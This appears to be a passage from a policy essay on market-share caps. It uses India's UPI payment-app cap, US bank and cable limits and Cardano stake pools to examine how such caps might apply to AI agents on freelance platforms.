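New competitors seem to explain most of the change. Navi and super.money, two apps that launched about two years earlier, had 5.5 percent of payments by May 2026, according to Outlook Business. That is close to the 6 points the leaders had lost since October 2024. Some of the newer apps attract customers with cashback and with credit cards linked to UPI. NPCI helped by approving 20 more companies in 2024 and investing in its own app, BHIM, which grew fivefold but still has only 1 percent.

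The threat of the cap may have encouraged some of these companies to enter, but there is little sign that it restrained the leaders. Their combined share rose from 80 percent in 2021 to 86 percent in May 2024, while the rule was in place. Most of the decline came after NPCI had given them until 2026 to comply. If fear of the cap had caused the decline, PhonePe would probably have lost more share than Google Pay, because it is much further above the limit, but it lost less.

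Part of the fall may also not reflect a loss of control, because Walmart, PhonePe's main backer, also controls Flipkart, which owns Super.money. NPCI's procedure adds up each app provider's payments but has no rule for combining separate providers with the same owner.

### The apps' case against the cap

PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, has opposed the rule since 2020. His main argument in 2022 was that an app can reduce its own share only by denying people a service they want. He said reaching 30 percent would mean refusing UPI payments to tens of millions of Indians.

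He also argues that PhonePe isn't keeping anyone out, because UPI has 450 million users and another 600 million people could still join through any app. In Free Press Journal's *'Lowest In World'*, he adds that NPCI designed the cap when WhatsApp was about to enter the market, and that more than 100 third-party apps now operate. PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari told Business Standard that the risk to the system from one app's failure is "a solved engineering problem", because users can easily switch to another app.

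These arguments partly undermine each other. If the apps are such close substitutes, a person whom PhonePe turns away loses little by joining another one. The rule also lets existing customers stay. The argument about open entry is stronger, since the newer apps have gained several percentage points, but the leader's share has hardly changed. At the pace of the last two years, Google Pay would fall to 30 percent in about eight months and PhonePe in nearly twelve years.

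### Bank deposits, cable television and stake pools

The US Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 limits how large a bank can grow through mergers but lets it keep growing by attracting customers. It bars a merger if the buyer already has more than 10 percent of US deposits or would have more than that afterward. By March 2023, both JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had passed 10 percent by attracting customers, according to *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023).

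The law also makes an exception when the bank for sale is failing. That allowed JPMorgan to buy First Republic in 2023, although it was already over the limit. Regulators wanted a quick rescue, and large banks are often best able to provide one, so the exception lifted the cap in a case where it would have blocked the purchase. PYMNTS describes a bill that would require regulators to find explicitly that overriding the limit is essential to financial stability.

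A cap can also fail in court. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to limit how many subscribers one cable company could serve, and the commission set the limit at 30 percent. A federal appeals court rejected that figure in 2001, the commission adopted it again in 2007, and the court struck it down in *Comcast v. FCC* (2009). The commission worried that a very large cable company could keep new channels from finding enough viewers. The judges held that the commission hadn't shown that a company with more than 30 percent could do this, since satellite companies had become serious competitors and offered channels another way to reach homes.

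Cardano, a blockchain, uses a softer limit. Its users commit coins to "stake pools", whose operators help run the network and share the rewards. Each pool's rewards stop growing once it holds a set fraction of the coins in circulation. In December 2020 Cardano lowered this saturation limit from 1/150 to 1/500, or 0.2 percent. A pool can still exceed the limit, but one with twice that amount earns about the same as a pool at the limit. Its members therefore receive about half as much per coin, which gives them a reason to leave.

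But the limit applies to pools, and one operator can run many. An operator with 50 full pools holds 10 percent of the coins without exceeding the limit. Cardano tries to discourage this with a bonus for pools in which the operator stakes its own coins, since an operator with several pools has to divide those coins among them. The bonus is too small to stop large operators, and some, including cryptocurrency exchanges, have run dozens of pools.

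### What to count in an agent market

The Indian cap counts payments, and the equivalent for a freelance platform would be jobs. An agent near a cap on jobs would have a reason to drop small clients and keep the best-paid work. An agent near a cap on revenue could instead cut its prices and do more jobs without exceeding the cap. Clients would benefit, though rivals might not survive the lower prices.

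The period over which market share is averaged matters more for AI agents than for payment apps. If an agent's sales grow 5 percent a week faster than its rivals' in a market of constant size, its current share is already about 37 percent by the time its three-month average reaches 30 percent. A weekly measure would catch the rise past 30 percent almost at once, but it would also penalise agents for one good week. A platform could use the weekly figure for warnings and a longer average for sanctions.

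Someone also has to define the market. If human freelancers do half the translations on a platform, an agent that does 40 percent of the AI translations does only 20 percent of the total. The cable case suggests that courts will expect a regulator to count the competitors customers can actually turn to.

The cap should usually apply to owners, since an owner could get around a cap on agents by running several, as some Cardano operators do with stake pools. A cap on owners would still allow every agent to depend on the same model.

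A cap on providers would address that dependence, but it could produce odd results. Under the Indian thresholds and the user shares of May 2026, ChatGPT would have to stop accepting new users. Gemini, with 27.7 percent, would get its second warning. Many of the people ChatGPT turned away would probably try Gemini, which would then reach the limit too. People with ChatGPT accounts could keep using it without limit, so the rule would mostly affect people who had never tried it.

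### Growth by merit and customers above the limit

An exemption for growth by merit avoids punishing the best agent, but a cap with that exemption would never restrict the leader in the replicator model. The cap could instead exempt only work won through quality and count work won through old ratings or default placement. A regulator would then have to decide why each client chose the agent, and questions like that make antitrust cases slow. A cap without exemptions is quicker to apply but can lower quality and slow growth, as in the earlier examples.

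How much clients lose depends on what the rule does once an agent exceeds the limit. Barring the leader from taking new customers suits payment apps because people use the same one for years. Many clients of a freelance platform post a single job, so nearly every job would come from a new customer and the leader would get little work. But a business with thousands of jobs would count as one existing customer, so it could give the leader ten times as much work without breaking the rule.

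A platform could instead limit the number of jobs an agent may accept, like the capacity limits in the simulated markets, or charge a higher commission on work above the cap. With the commission, clients who badly need the leading agent can still hire it, while others have a reason to look elsewhere. This resembles Cardano's approach, which works well because one pool is much like another. If the leading agent is far better than its rivals, its clients may pay the higher commission, leaving its market share unchanged.

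### Who checks

NPCI can enforce a cap more easily than most regulators because nearly all UPI payments pass through its system. Apps have to report only the remaining payments, by the third day of the next month. NPCI can also recognise new customers, because each one has to link a phone to the app. A freelance platform can also count its own jobs, but it may not know who owns the agents. If agents work on several platforms, no operator sees the total, so the owners would have to report to a common authority that can check their figures.

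NPCI also has a conflict of interest, because it sets the cap, grants the exemptions and runs a competing app, BHIM. BHIM has 1 percent of the market, so it isn't an important rival yet. The conflict could be more serious on an agent platform, since an operator with its own agents would gain whenever it froze a more successful competitor's agent. An independent auditor with access to the platform's records would be a better judge of market shares and exemptions.

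### Why a late cap is hard to enforce

A halt to new customers reduces the leader's share only as the rest of the market grows. If the leader's own sales stay constant, this is how much the whole market has to grow before the share falls to 30 percent:

| Leader's share when the halt begins | Market growth needed |
|---|---|
| 33% | 10% |
| 45.1% (PhonePe, October 2026) | 50% |
| 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 200% |

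For PhonePe, that means about 226 million new UPI users, all joining other apps and paying as often as today's users do. PhonePe hopes UPI will reach one billion users over the next decade. If UPI grows to that size at a steady pace, the halt would have to last about four years, or longer if the newcomers made fewer payments than existing users. In a market that has stopped growing, a halt to new customers would do very little, so the regulator would have to take existing ones away.

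Delaying a cap also increases the number of customers it affects. In November 2020 UPI handled about 2 billion payments a month, and the two leading apps together exceeded their 30 percent limits by about 20 points, or 0.4 billion payments. By October 2026 the excess had fallen to 17 points, but UPI was handling more than 23 billion payments a month, so the excess was about 3.9 billion payments. If the cap were enforced, smaller apps would have to handle roughly ten times as many extra payments as they would have in 2020. By Nigam's account, PhonePe has spent $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion on its UPI business over a decade. That investment gives it more reason to resist the cap.

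Each postponement makes the next deadline less believable. After the rules appeared in 2021, Nigam said PhonePe would keep adding users despite the cap, Inc42 reported. In October 2026 he said PhonePe would obey an order to stop. But a market leader that expects another extension has little reason to prepare to stop adding users, and a small app can't safely hire staff for customers who may never arrive. NPCI then finds the small apps unready and has to extend the deadline again. Outlook Business predicted in 2022 that the extensions would continue until smaller apps grew.

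NPCI had considered phasing in its cap. Inc42's *Govt Caps UPI Transactions To Limit Negative Impact On Payment System* describes limits of 50 percent in the first year, 40 in the second and 33 from the third. Nigam said at the time that no app was near 50 percent, so the first limit would not have forced any app to turn customers away, and it would have given the leading apps notice of the later limits. But NPCI never issued the rules for its 33 percent cap, which were due in April 2020. An anonymous source told Entrackr that lobbying by the apps might have been the reason.

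A regulator of AI agents would probably need to set market share caps before any agent came near them. An agent whose share grows 5 percent a week relative to its rivals' combined share takes about five weeks to go from 25 percent of the market, where NPCI sends its first warning, to 30 percent. If it kept growing at that rate through a two-year grace period like the one NPCI gave, it would have almost 99 percent of the market by the deadline.
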